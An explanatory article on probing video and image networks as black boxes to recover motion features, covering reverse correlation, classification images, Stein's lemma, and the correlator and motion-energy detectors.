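# Black-box probing of the motion features learned by vision networks

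## What does it mean to probe a vision network as a black box?

Probing a vision network as a black box means working out what it computes from its responses to chosen inputs, without using its weights or gradients. The experimenter shows the network controlled images or short videos and infers which features drive its responses. Physiologists developed many of the methods to study single nerve cells, and psychologists developed others to study the judgements of human observers. In networks that process video, the features of interest are motion features, which are patterns across space and time, such as a dark edge moving left, whose movement affects the response.

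Suppose a network trained on traffic footage outputs "leftward" when a car crosses the frame from right to left. The output is correct, but it could have several causes. The network may respond to the car's displacement from frame to frame. It may respond only to changes in brightness over time, if most leftward clips came from one street whose lamps flickered on camera. Or it may respond to a cue visible in a single frame, such as the direction the car faces, since cars that drive left usually face left. More footage of the same kind will not distinguish these causes, because they occur together in it. A parked car that faces left, a clip played backwards, or lamps flickering over an empty road can help tell them apart.

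Preparing the data can also introduce static cues. Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, trained a small network, MotionNet, to classify the direction and speed of sliding photographs. Sliding an image by anything other than a whole number of pixels requires interpolating between pixels, which can leave a trace in the image. At one pixel per frame, only diagonal movement would have required interpolation, so the network could have identified it from the trace alone. Rideaux and Welchman therefore chose speeds at which every direction required interpolation.

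### Levels of access

An experimenter can have three levels of access to a vision network. At the first, they see only the network's final output, such as the label "leftward", perhaps with a probability. At the second, they can also record the responses of internal units, which are single elements of the network that each respond with a number. The third adds access to the weights, which determine how each unit combines its inputs, and the gradients, which give the change in a response for a small change in each pixel. Probing counts as black-box at the first two levels, provided that the experimenter draws conclusions from stimuli and responses alone.

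Writers on AI auditing define black-box access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) limits it to inputs and outputs, and classes access to inner activations as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses grey-box to mean access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool-call records. Counting recorded units as black-box matches the position of a physiologist, whose electrode picks up a cell's firing but not the strengths of its synapses.

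When a developer withholds a network's weights, outsiders have little choice but to probe it. Researchers who can record internal units usually have the weights too, so their reasons for probing need more explanation. In *How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow?*, de Jong, Paredes-Vallés and de Croon (2020) trained their own version of FlowNetS, a network that takes two frames and outputs optical flow, the map of how far and in which direction each point moves. Although they had all the weights, they chose to show the network drifting waves and record its units. Gradient-based attribution marks the pixels that influenced an output, but in their view it leaves unclear where a flow estimate comes from. Feature visualisation, which adjusts an input until a unit responds strongly, tends to produce noisy, fine-grained patterns. The standard remedies work poorly for motion because penalising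 fine detail also removes detail that a flow network may need, and jittering the image during the search changes the flow being studied.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), on the auditing of AI systems generally, lists further advantages of black-box tests: they do not depend on a system's inner workings, are easy to repeat, and measure how the system really behaves. However, they measure that behavior only on the inputs tested. Casper and colleagues object that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so evaluators use heuristics to pick relevant ones, and their choice biases the result. In a motion probe, for example, an experimenter who shows only drifting stripes will describe every unit in terms of stripes.

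### Video as a block of pixels

Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, treated a video as a solid block of frames stacked in order, in which each pixel has a horizontal position x, a vertical position y and a time t. In a slice along x and t, a stationary vertical bar appears as a strip parallel to the time axis. A moving bar appears as a slanted strip, and the faster the bar moves, the more the strip slants away from that axis. Flicker across the whole screen appears as bands at right angles to the time axis. Motion can therefore be detected by looking for a slant in the slice.

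A filter is a set of weights over the pixels and frames of a block of video. Its linear response is the sum of each weight multiplied by the brightness at that pixel and frame, measured from mean grey. Some filters are separable, meaning that their weights are the product of one spatial profile and one time course. A separable filter can respond strongly to a moving edge, but as Adelson and Bergen show, it responds equally well to leftward and rightward movement because its weights aren't tilted across space and time. A tilted filter is the sum of at least two separable filters.

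Tilt alone is still not enough. Over a full cycle of drifting stripes, the output of a linear filter swings equally far above and below zero, so its average is the same for both directions. Emerson, Bergen and Adelson (1992), in *Directionally Selective Complex Cells and the Computation of Motion Energy*, make this point: a tilted linear filter may swing more widely for one direction, but some nonlinear step must turn the wider swing into a higher mean response. The simplest description with such a step is the linear-nonlinear model,

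r = f(k · s),

where s is the stimulus written out as a list of pixel values, k is the filter, k · s is the linear response and f is one fixed nonlinear function. The first layer of MotionNet has exactly this form. Each unit there takes a weighted sum over 6 × 6 pixels and 6 frames, adds a constant, and sets negative totals to zero. Deeper units combine many such responses, and a single filter may describe them poorly.

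Direction selectivity is a stronger response to movement in one direction than to the same pattern moving the opposite way. The usual measure is the index

DSI = (R_pref − R_null) / (R_pref + R_null),

where R_pref is the response to the preferred direction and R_null the response to the opposite, or null, direction. A unit with responses of 9 and 3 scores 0.5. Equal responses score 0, and a unit that is silent in the null direction scores 1.

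Other definitions of the index give different values for the same unit. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* computes several, including one that divides by R_pref alone and would give 0.67 for the unit above. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) treats each response as a vector pointing in the tested direction, then divides the length of the vector sum by the sum of the responses. A unit whose response follows 1 + cos θ, where θ is the angle from its preferred direction, scores 1 on the usual index and 0.5 on this one.

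Negative responses are a bigger problem. *Organization of Neural Population Code in Mouse Visual System* applied the usual index to fluorescence changes, which can be negative, and had to discard 648 values below 0 and 1,561 above 2 in a set of 26,186 cells. Network units often take negative values too if the experimenter records them before the nonlinear step. Responses of 4 and −2 give an index of 3, or 1 if the denominator uses absolute values, as in *An inhibitory brainstem pathway reduces visual detection during background motion*.

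### Two classic motion detectors

Most tests of motion mechanisms start from two hand-built detectors. The older is the correlator, which, according to *Nonlinear circuits for naturalistic visual motion estimation*, entered the field as a model of how beetles turn in response to a moving scene. Take two neighbouring points, a on the left and b on the right, and two frames, 1 and 2. The correlator computes

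y = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂.

The product a₁b₂ is large when whatever was at a in frame 1 has reached b in frame 2. The other product is large for leftward motion, so y is positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward. In continuous time, a delay on one of the two signals replaces the earlier frame. *Temporal covariance model of human motion perception* (van Santen and Sperling, 1984) extended the scheme to people who watched bars of varying brightness and judged whether the pattern moved left or right.

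The second detector, the motion energy model of Adelson and Bergen, uses two filters with the same tilt, a quarter cycle apart, and adds the squares of their outputs. When stripes drift past, one output follows a cosine and the other a sine, and because cos² + sin² = 1 the sum stays constant. It is also the same for a light bar and a dark one. Reduced to the same two points and two frames, the energies are

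E_right = (a₁ + b₂)² + (b₁ − a₂)²

E_left = (a₁ − b₂)² + (b₁ + a₂)².

Subtracting one from the other gives the opponent energy. When the squares are multiplied out, everything cancels except the cross terms:

E_right − E_left = 4(a₁b₂ − b₁a₂) = 4y.

Simple stimuli show what each stage does. Brightness is 1 for light, −1 for dark and 0 for grey.

| Stimulus | E_right | E_left | Correlator y |
|---|---|---|---|
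| Light spot steps from a to b | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Dark spot steps from a to b | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Light spot steps from b to a | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Light spot stays at a | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both points flash in frame 1 only | 2 | 2 | 0 |

An experimenter who recorded only E_right would find that the unit prefers rightward motion and has a direction selectivity index of 1. But the unit also responds at half strength to a stationary spot and to a flash. Only the subtraction removes those responses, so a high index does not rule out flicker or a static pattern as the cause of a response.

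Adelson and Bergen proved that opponent energy is equivalent to the correlator, up to a constant factor, when each tilted filter in the energy model is the sum of two separable filters. With three or more separable parts, an energy model no longer matches a single correlator, but it can still be written as a sum of correlators, according to the review *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*. Thresholds inside the detector also break the equivalence, because the order of the operations then affects the result.

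The intermediate stages of the correlator and the energy detector differ even where their outputs are identical. Emerson and colleagues used this difference to study cells in the visual cortex of cats. They flashed random light and dark bars at 16 positions and measured how far the response to a pair of bars departed from the sum of the responses to each bar alone. When this interaction is plotted over distance and delay, it should be tilted for a one-direction energy unit but not for any stage of the correlator. The cells showed the tilt, though the sample was small, with five direction-selective cells. The study illustrates how access to internal units can distinguish two detectors that cannot be told apart by their final output.

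### Random, parametric and optimised probes

A random probe is a stream of noise in which each pixel typically takes an independent value in each frame. Reverse correlation relates the noise to the network's responses. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied two versions of this method to artificial networks. Classification images, from psychophysics, need only the choice made on each trial, so they work on a network that returns only a label. Spike-triggered averaging, from physiology, uses the graded response of a single unit. With noise, the experimenter does not have to choose a feature in advance, but the analysis still depends on assumptions. The plain average gives an unbiased filter only if the noise is suitably symmetric, and the noise must make the unit respond.

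Parametric probes vary a few properties of a simple pattern. *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?* (2026) presented a motion network with striped patches drifting in 12 directions at 64 combinations of spatial and temporal frequency, 768 stimuli in all, and assigned each unit the combination that made its response vary most. Such a sweep assumes that the unit's feature lies in or near the chosen family of patterns. It will find a preferred grating for any responsive unit, including one whose real feature is a corner or an expanding ring. When the family fits, the results agree well with those from random stimuli. De Jong and colleagues note that for simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex, filter parameters estimated from random stimuli and from drifting waves correlated highly.

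To optimise a probe, the experimenter searches for the input that activates a unit most strongly. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) treats this technique, activation maximisation, as a descendant of the physiologist's search for a cell's receptive field. The technique assumes that the search finds the peak and that one peak describes the unit fairly. The second assumption fails for a unit that responds equally to two unrelated patterns. Most versions follow the gradient, so they are not black-box methods. A black-box search uses only the unit's responses and usually needs many more queries.

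### Responding, encoding and using

All of these probes first establish that a unit responds to something. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026), a network judged the direction of moving dots, and the experimenters tested whether each unit's activity changed with coherence, the share of dots moving together. In the convolutional part, the activity of 63.3% of units changed with coherence for both leftward and rightward motion, and that of 4.2% for leftward motion only. Most units there therefore responded to leftward motion in some sense, but if a unit's activity changes in the same way for both directions, it can't be used to tell which one is on the screen.

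A unit or group of units encodes a feature if a decoder, a second and usually simpler model, can be trained to recover the feature from their responses. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) trained decoders to read the direction of moving objects from networks' responses to natural clips. The decoders worked better on networks trained on video than on networks trained on still images. The researchers then replaced the objects with random pixels that followed the same paths. On these clips, the decoders for the video networks fell to chance, while decoders reading neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area for object vision, kept working. The video networks' responses to ordinary clips therefore made direction decodable through signals tied to appearance. A decoder trained afresh on the random-pixel clips might still have found direction in some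 other form.

A network uses a feature if its output on the task would change if the feature changed inside it and all else stayed the same. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, show that using a feature can differ greatly from responding to it or encoding it. In the video networks V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, they found many internal units with smooth tuning to direction, and a linear decoder could read direction from the middle layers. But shifting the internal activity along one decoder axis left the decoded direction more than 80 degrees from its target, close to the 90 degrees expected by chance. Shifting it along all the axes they had found brought the error below half a degree.

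The same networks also carried information that separated physically possible from impossible videos, and the internal patterns for that judgement hardly overlapped with those for direction. A clearly tuned, easily decoded feature may thus contribute little to a judgement that seems to require it. Even the successful steering changed only a decoder's output, which is weaker evidence that the network uses the feature than a change in the network's own answer would be. It also required changing the network's internal activity directly. In black-box probing, the experimenter can change only the input, so showing that a network uses a feature requires stimuli that change that feature while holding fixed the features that usually vary with it.

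## How does reverse correlation recover a feature from random stimuli?

In traffic footage, cars that drive left also face left, so we can't tell from a network's responses whether it is responding to the motion or to the way the car faces. Random noise removes such correlations because each pixel in each frame takes an independent random value. If a unit responds more strongly when a particular pixel is bright, its response depends on that pixel. Reverse correlation tests for this dependence at every pixel in every frame at once.

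### The procedure

1. Draw N noise clips. Each clip is a list s of d numbers, one for every pixel in every frame, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero (mid-grey) and variance σ². The clip must cover the unit's memory, meaning all the past frames that can affect its response.
2. Show the clips to the network and record one response r for each, such as a unit's activity after the last frame. Reset a recurrent network between clips, because otherwise earlier clips will affect the response.
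3. Form the response-weighted average. Subtract the mean response r̄ from each response, multiply each clip by the result, and average the products: w = (1/N) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) sᵢ. The average w is itself a short clip, with positive weights where brightness raised the response and negative weights where it lowered it.
4. Correct for correlations in the noise by multiplying w by the inverse of the clips' covariance matrix. For white noise this amounts to dividing by σ².
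5. Test the result against shuffled responses. Reassign the responses to the clips at random, recompute the average, note its largest weight, and repeat many times. A weight in the real average counts if it exceeds 95% of these maxima.

Step 5 uses the maximum because a clip has so many pixels. With 2,048 inputs, a separate 5% test on each would pass about 102 by chance.

Steps 1 to 3 follow Chichilnisky's *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (2001), a guide for physiologists who record from the retina. That method sums the stimuli that preceded each spike and divides by the number of spikes. Network responses can be negative and may sum to nearly zero, so dividing by N is safer than dividing by their sum. Borji and Lin note that the corrected average in step 4 is the same as a least-squares regression of the responses on the pixels. For white noise, the textbook chapter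 *Neural Encoding II* (2000) shows that the rescaled average is the best linear predictor of a cell's firing rate.

The average gives the filter of a linear-nonlinear unit, but not its nonlinear function f. To find f, Chichilnisky uses the estimated filter to compute the linear response to each stimulus, groups stimuli with similar values, and takes the mean recorded response in each group. Using separate data for the two estimates is sometimes important to avoid bias. The model can then predict responses to new noise. For one cell in a monkey's retina, its predictions had a typical error of 0.384 spikes per time bin. Using the average response to nine earlier presentations of the same noise as the prediction gave nearly the same error, 0.382.

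Most trained networks give the same response each time they receive the same clip, which makes this check stricter. If the unit is linear-nonlinear and the filter estimate is good, its responses to fresh clips lie on a single curve when plotted against the linear response. If scatter remains even with more data, the unit also responds to something else.

### Why the average points along the filter

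For a unit with response r = f(k · s), where k is the unknown filter and f the unknown nonlinear function, averaging random clips s weighted by their responses can recover k up to a scale factor. Each clip can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one axis for every pixel of every frame. Gaussian white noise is spherically symmetric in this space, meaning that arrows of a given length are equally likely to point in any direction. Every clip s therefore has an equally likely mirror image s* on the other side of the line along k. Both have the same dot product with k, so the unit responds equally to both. When the average adds them, their components perpendicular to k cancel, leaving a multiple of k. Chichilnisky's proof, which uses this argument, works for any f that does not make these multiples sum to zero.

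For Gaussian noise, the size of the multiple is also easy to find. Let k have length 1 and write u = k · s. The part of s at right angles to k is independent of u and averages to zero, so

E[s r] = E[u f(u)] k,

where E stands for the average over the noise. The Gaussian density p satisfies u p(u) = −σ² p′(u). Integration by parts then moves the derivative from p to f and gives E[u f(u)] = σ² E[f′(u)]. Therefore

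E[s r] = σ² E[f′(k · s)] k.

The formula also holds for filters of other lengths. The experimenter recovers k up to an unknown scale, which depends on the average slope of f.

Suppose that a unit's inputs are the two neighbouring points a and b from the classic motion detectors, with a on the left, in each of two frames. Its response is r = max(0, a₁ + b₂), and the noise has variance 1. The slope of r with respect to both a₁ and b₂ is 1 for half the clips and 0 for the rest, which averages to ½. The response-weighted average is therefore ½ for a₁ and b₂ and zero for the other two inputs. This pattern is slanted towards rightward motion, and the experimenter has found it without knowing that the unit sets negative sums to zero.

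This result comes from communications engineering. Bussgang (1952), in *Crosscorrelation Functions of Amplitude-Distorted Gaussian Signals*, proved that distorting only one of two Gaussian signals scales their cross-correlation by a constant factor and preserves its shape, even when an amplifier clips the signal severely. In a probe, the undistorted signal is the brightness of one pixel, and the distorted signal is the linear response passed through f. Bussgang lists the factor for several devices, including 0.5 for a rectifier that blocks negative values, which matches the average slope in the example above.

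### What happens when the noise is not symmetric

Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, worked out when the spike-triggered average recovers the filter given unlimited data. Spherically symmetric noise is sufficient as long as the stimuli that trigger spikes have a nonzero mean along the filter. Without that symmetry, there is always some nonlinear function for which the estimate stays wrong, even with unlimited stimuli.

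Noise with only two values, black and white, is common because it gives higher contrast, but it lacks the rotational symmetry of Gaussian noise. Consider a unit with three inputs and filter weights of 3, 1 and 1, which responds with 1 if the weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If each input is either +1 or −1, the first input always decides the sign, because it contributes 3 and the other two contribute at most 2 combined. The response-weighted average is then (½, 0, 0), which misses the two smaller weights. Gaussian noise would recover the proportions 3:1:1.

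The error is often smaller in practice. Chichilnisky notes that two-valued noise still gives the right proportions for units that are exactly linear or that only set negative sums to zero. The proportions are also nearly right if each input to the unit blends many independent draws, because their sum is nearly Gaussian. They are not guaranteed to be exact for units that add a constant before rectifying, like those in the first layer of MotionNet, but the error is small if many pixels contribute and none dominates.

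Correcting for correlations, as in step 4, works only for some stimuli. It works for blurred Gaussian noise because it makes the distribution of stimuli symmetric again. Natural clips usually remain asymmetric after the correction, so Paninski advises caution with averages computed from them. Regressing a unit's responses on ordinary video can therefore yield a filter that is wrong even though it is stable and smooth.

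Reverse correlation can also fail when a unit has memory, because the model assumes that the unit's response depends only on the stimulus and not on its earlier responses. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall, in *What causes a neuron to spike?*, tested standard reverse correlation on a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest model neuron with dynamics over time. The method failed to recover the neuron's computation, which was known in advance. A recurrent video network similarly carries information from frame to frame, so a filter estimated over a few frames may describe it poorly.

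### The average gradient of a whole network

The mirror-image argument needs a unit with a single filter, but integration by parts does not. Let F be any smooth function of the clip that does not grow too fast, such as the output of an entire network. For pixel i, the Gaussian density satisfies sᵢ p(s) = −σ² ∂p/∂sᵢ. Multiplying by F, integrating over all clips and moving the derivative from p to F gives

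E[s F(s)] = σ² E[∇F(s)].

Here ∇F is the gradient of F with respect to the clip. This result is Stein's lemma. Networks built from rectifiers have kinks where the gradient is undefined, but these make up a vanishingly small share of possible clips, so they do not affect the average.

So reverse correlation estimates the network's average gradient over the noise, even for a deep network with no single filter. An experimenter with access to the weights could compute the gradient for each noise clip and average the results. The black-box version obtains the same pattern from responses alone but needs more queries. Changing the noise variance, or adding the noise to a natural clip instead of a grey screen, averages the gradient over a different set of clips and may give a different pattern.

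If F combines several filters k₁, k₂ and so on, the average is a weighted sum of them, in which each weight is the average slope of F with respect to that filter's output. The sum can look unlike any of its parts. Suppose that a unit adds the rectified outputs of two filters, one tilted for rightward motion and one for leftward:

cos(ωx − νt) + cos(ωx + νt) = 2 cos(ωx) cos(νt).

The right-hand side is a stationary pattern of flickering stripes. An experimenter who saw only the average would report a flicker detector, although the unit contains two motion filters. If positive and negative slopes cancel, as they do when a unit squares its filter's output, the average is zero.

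### How many clips are enough?

A clip of 16 × 16 pixels and 8 frames has 2,048 inputs. For a linear unit with a filter of length 1, the response-weighted average consists of the true part σ²k and a random error. The error has a variance of about σ⁴/N at each input, which gives it a total squared length of about 2048σ⁴/N, compared with σ⁴ for the true part. The match between estimate and truth, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, is therefore about

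1/√(1 + 2048/N).

The match is 0.71 with as many clips as inputs, 0.95 with ten times as many clips, and 0.99 with about 101,000 clips. Paninski proved the same scaling for spiking cells, where the angular error grows with the square root of the number of inputs and shrinks with the square root of the number of spikes.

For nonlinear units, which need more clips, 2048/N must be multiplied by a factor c. This factor is the variance of the response divided by the product of σ² and the squared average slope. A unit that outputs only the sign of its linear response has no useful slope, so E[u f(u)]/σ² replaces the average slope.

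| Unit | c | Match at N = 2,048 | Match at N = 20,480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Sets negative sums to zero | 1.36 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Reports only the sign of the sum | 1.57 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Responds only above two standard deviations | 11.0 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Reducing the response to a yes or no loses surprisingly little information. A high threshold loses much more, because the unit does not respond to about 98% of the clips.

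Regression on the clips shown can improve on the plain average when N is well above d, because it removes chance correlations in the sample. For a noiseless linear unit, it recovers the filter exactly from 2,048 independent clips by solving 2,048 equations. For a unit that sets negative sums to zero, it raises the match at 20,480 clips from 0.94 to about 0.98.

In a real experiment the true filter is unknown, so the experimenter has to estimate the match. One way is to split the clips in half and compute an average from each half. If the errors in the two averages are independent, the cosine between them is roughly the square of the match that either half achieves. A cosine of 0.81 would imply a match of about 0.9. This tests whether there were enough clips, but it can't rule out bias, because a biased estimate can be as repeatable as a correct one.

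Larger videos require more clips. Sixteen frames of 224 × 224 pixels have 802,816 inputs, so even a linear unit would need about eight million clips for a match of 0.95. Coarser noise reduces this number. If the noise consists of 14 × 14 pixel blocks, each held for two frames, the same video has only 2,048 independent values. But the estimate then gives only the total weight in each block, so it cannot resolve a feature that moves one pixel per frame.

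*Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks* (Tsai and Cox, 2015) treated image networks as black boxes and used an adaptive search, an evolutionary algorithm, to find the stimulus that most excites a unit. The search was allowed up to 100 evaluations per input value, which would be 204,800 for the small clip above. With that many noise clips, reverse correlation would recover a linear unit's feature with a match of 0.995. The adaptive search is more useful for a unit that hardly responds to noise. Because it may stop at a local peak, Tsai and Cox ran each search from several random starting points.

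### Classification images

Classification images need only the label that a network returns. Suppose that a network labels clips "left" or "right". On each trial the experimenter adds a faint edge to the noise, drifting left (signal 1) or right (signal 2), and records the label (1 for "left", 2 for "right"). The trials fall into four cells according to signal and response. Writing n₁₂ for the average noise on trials with signal 1 and response 2, the classification image is

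c = (n₁₂ + n₂₂) − (n₁₁ + n₂₁).

The averages include only the noise, not the edge. The two cells in the first bracket contain the noise from clips the network answered "right", and the two in the second contain the noise from clips it answered "left". If the network compares each clip with a template, the difference between the brackets estimates that template.

Errors are especially informative because the noise must have outweighed the signal. Suppose a network applies one linear template and labels 75% of the clips correctly. When it answers "right" to a rightward edge, the noise along the template averages 0.42 standard deviations towards "right". When it answers "right" to a leftward edge, the average is 1.27. Errors are only a third as common as correct answers at this accuracy, however, so experimenters usually choose a signal faint enough to produce plenty of them.

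If the noise has mean zero and the network has no bias towards either label, the formula reduces to the average noise for one label minus the average noise for the other, whichever signal was present, so the signals can be left out. A label is the output of a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the average-gradient formula needs a small change. The average now measures how the probability of a label would change if the mean of the noise shifted slightly towards a given pattern.

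### White noise and image classifiers

Borji and Lin applied these methods to classifiers for still images. They began with networks that distinguished two handwritten digits, either 1 and 7 or 5 and 6, and used about 10 million trials. The resulting maps highlighted the strokes that differ between the digits. The maps became fainter as the share of noise increased, but remained recognisable even with pure noise.

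One experiment used a ten-way classifier trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, that classified 99.2% of real test digits correctly. The classifier labelled one million pure-noise images of 28 × 28 pixels, and the images that received each label were averaged to make a map for that digit. Most of the noise images received the label 8, yet the maps for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise by eye. By about 10,000 images, the maps had begun to resemble digits.

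Borji and Lin measured how much information the maps contain by using them as a classifier, giving each test image the label of the map with which it had the largest dot product. The maps from the MNIST network reached 25.8% accuracy, where chance is 10%. Maps from logistic regression, a linear classifier, did not look like digits but reached 47.6%, so a map's appearance is a poor guide to how much information it contains. The actual weights of the logistic regression reached 83.8% in the same test. Part of the gap may come from rarely chosen labels, whose maps average few images. The map for each of the ten labels also mixes that label's weights with those of the other labels, and averaging more noise images would not separate them.

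On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the maps produced from a million noise images were unrecognisable. Classifying the test images with these maps still gave 23.71% accuracy, not far below the 28.69% from using the average training image of each class.

Borji and Lin then replaced white noise with random mixtures of wavelets whose statistics came from the training images. With a million samples, accuracy rose to 35.5% on MNIST and fell to 21.67% on CIFAR-10. It was 41.21% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where the classifier assigned 484,047 of the million samples to one class and three to another. In a further test on MNIST, a briefly trained generative network produced noise with faint traces of digits, and about 100 images were enough for a recognisable map. Such noise reduces the number of queries needed by limiting the patterns that can appear, but a digit in the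 map is weaker evidence about the classifier because the stimuli already contained traces of digits.

The method barely worked on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With maps from a million structured noise images, the best result was an accuracy of 0.18%, for ResNet-152, where chance is 0.1%. That network assigned no noise images to 564 of the classes, so those classes had no map. GoogLeNet put all the noise into a single class. Borji and Lin acknowledge as a limitation that the noise images were only 32 × 32 pixels, while the networks had been trained on 224 × 224 images. The experiment shows the main obstacle to using the method on large classifiers that return only labels, which is that noise can't reveal a network's features if the label never changes.

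The maps can also be used to attack the network, by blending the map for a target digit into images of other digits. This attack needs no gradients or probabilities, but it is weak. When the map made up 80% of the blend, the network classified 21% of the images as the target digit. At 50%, the rate was 10.2%, about chance.

Reverse correlation worked better for detecting tampering. Borji and Lin placed a small cross in the top left corner of half the zeros in the training set and relabelled them as ones. The trained network classified clean digits almost perfectly but misread every zero with the cross. Its classification images showed a strong response exactly where the cross had been placed. Because Borji and Lin had planted the feature, they could check this result. A second digit network and one trained on CIFAR-10, each with a different mark, gave similar results. They also computed the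 average gradient over the training images, which showed the mark less clearly. By the formula above, a noise average is also an average gradient, but it is taken over noise, which contains no real digits to obscure the mark.

Finally, they recorded individual units and averaged a million random patterns for each. The averages for first-layer units matched the trained weights. In the CIFAR-10 network, some rectified units produced no filter, so they replaced the rectifiers with a smooth function, tanh. A rectifier that the noise never activates has an average slope of zero, and more samples would not help.

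### Networks with moving input

These experiments all use still images, and Borji and Lin list activity recognition among possible future uses. *ELM Solutions for Event-Based Systems* (2014) had already applied reverse correlation to a network with time-varying input. The network learned to signal when a particular pattern occurred across several input channels over time. Probing it with random noise then recovered a pattern that matched the target, so the network was unlikely to be relying on a simpler cue, such as the rhythm of the signals or their average strength.

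*Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) computed response-weighted averages of the stimuli for units inside convolutional networks that predicted the firing of retinal cells. In networks trained on white noise, first-layer units had small filters, about 200 micrometres wide on the retina. Training on natural image sequences produced filters with coarser spatial detail and slower time courses, and the second-layer filters were more varied. The published filters are in separable form, which has no slant across space and time, so checking for direction selectivity would require the full average.

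The noise can also vary something other than pixels, such as velocity. For a cell that adds up local motion signals from its inputs, Chichilnisky suggests a moving pattern whose direction and speed follow Gaussian noise. In a related example from *Neural Encoding II*, a linear filter applied to the velocity of a moving image predicts the firing rate of H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly. Such a probe needs far fewer inputs than one made of pixels, but it assumes that the unit responds to velocity. If faster movement made the screen flicker more, a unit driven by flicker would also appear to have a velocity filter.

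Joukes, Hartmann and Krekelberg (2014), in *Motion detection based on recurrent network dynamics*, presented pixel noise to a network trained to detect motion. The network's 26 outputs reproduced how 26 cells in the middle temporal area, a motion-processing region of the monkey's brain, respond to patterns sliding left or right. To limit the number of inputs, the researchers made the noise bars two pixels wide, which left 375 positions in each of five time steps, or 1,875 inputs. They presented two million noise stimuli, more than 1,000 per input. Even so, the response-weighted average for an example output unit showed no clear slant and contained little information, because the network had learned to respond similarly to a pattern and its negative.

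## Which motion features does simple averaging miss, and what finds them?

The average from Joukes and colleagues' motion network is nearly empty because of a general problem with averaging. A noise clip s is as likely to appear as its negative −s, so if both produce the same response, they cancel in the average. The two classic motion detectors respond the same way to s and −s, and the correlator is small enough to check this by hand.

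### A correlator probed with +1 and −1

Take the correlator y = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂ and let each of its four inputs be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. This gives 16 possible clips. The output is 2 for four of them, −2 for another four and 0 for the remaining eight. The four clips with an output of 2 are:

| a₁ | b₁ | a₂ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
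| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Each column adds up to zero, as do the columns for the four clips with an output of −2. Clips with an output of 0 contribute nothing. The average of y times any one input is therefore exactly 0, however much data the experimenter collects.

The columns are related to each other, though. In all four clips, a₁ equals b₂, and b₁ is the opposite of a₂. Multiplying y by a pair of inputs before averaging reveals this:

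E[y a₁b₂] = E[a₁²b₂²] − E[a₁b₁a₂b₂] = 1 − 0 = 1

E[y b₁a₂] = E[a₁b₁a₂b₂] − E[b₁²a₂²] = 0 − 1 = −1

The other four pairs average to 0, so the two nonzero averages reproduce the correlator's formula. A table of these averages for every pair of inputs is an estimate of the second-order kernel, which describes how strongly the response depends on the product of each pair.

Averaging misses motion energy units in the same way, because they add squared filter outputs, and squaring removes the sign. *Spike-triggered covariance* (Samengo and Gollisch, 2012) gives the energy model as the standard example of a unit whose average is exactly zero.

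### From pairs to filters

With Gaussian noise, multiplying the network's response by each input and averaging the products gives the network's average gradient. Multiplying the response by pairs of inputs and averaging gives its average Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives ∇²F. Each entry of the Hessian describes how the effect of one input changes as another increases.

To derive this, differentiate the Gaussian density p twice:

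∂²p/∂sᵢ∂sⱼ = (sᵢsⱼ − σ²δᵢⱼ) p / σ⁴,

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiply both sides by the response F, integrate over all clips, and integrate by parts twice to move both derivatives from p to F. Each step changes the sign, so the two changes cancel:

E[(ssᵀ − σ²I) F(s)] = σ⁴ E[∇²F(s)].

Here ssᵀ is the table of products of every two inputs, and I is the identity matrix.

Kinks matter here, although they did not for the gradient. A rectifier is straight on either side of zero, so its second derivative is concentrated at the kink. For a rectified filter of length 1 in noise of variance 1, the left-hand side correctly gives 0.4 along the filter. Computing the Hessian of a rectifier network from its weights, clip by clip, would give zero almost every time and miss the curvature at the kink.

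Suppose the response depends on the clip only through m filters, so that F(s) = g(k₁ · s, …, kₘ · s). By the chain rule, the average Hessian is a weighted sum of the products kᵢkⱼᵀ, so it gives zero for any pattern at right angles to all the filters. Eigenvectors are the patterns that the matrix only rescales, and those with nonzero eigenvalues are therefore mixtures of the filters. Statisticians call this method principal Hessian directions. According to *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025), it finds the whole set of filters if the average Hessian of g is invertible. For a unit that squares the output of one filter, *On Stein's Identity and Near-Optimal Estimation in High-dimensional Index Models* (2017) shows that pair averages recover the filter up to its sign, while the single-input average fails.

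For the two classic detectors in Gaussian noise of variance 1, the eigenvalues are:

| Eigenvector | Correlator y | Rightward energy E_right |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ + b₂ | 1 | 4 |
| b₁ − a₂ | 1 | 4 |
| a₁ − b₂ | −1 | 0 |
| b₁ + a₂ | −1 | 0 |

The correlator is built from products, not filters, but it appears in the analysis as two excitatory filters tilted for rightward motion and two suppressive filters tilted for leftward motion. This is the opponent energy model, which has the same output as the correlator.

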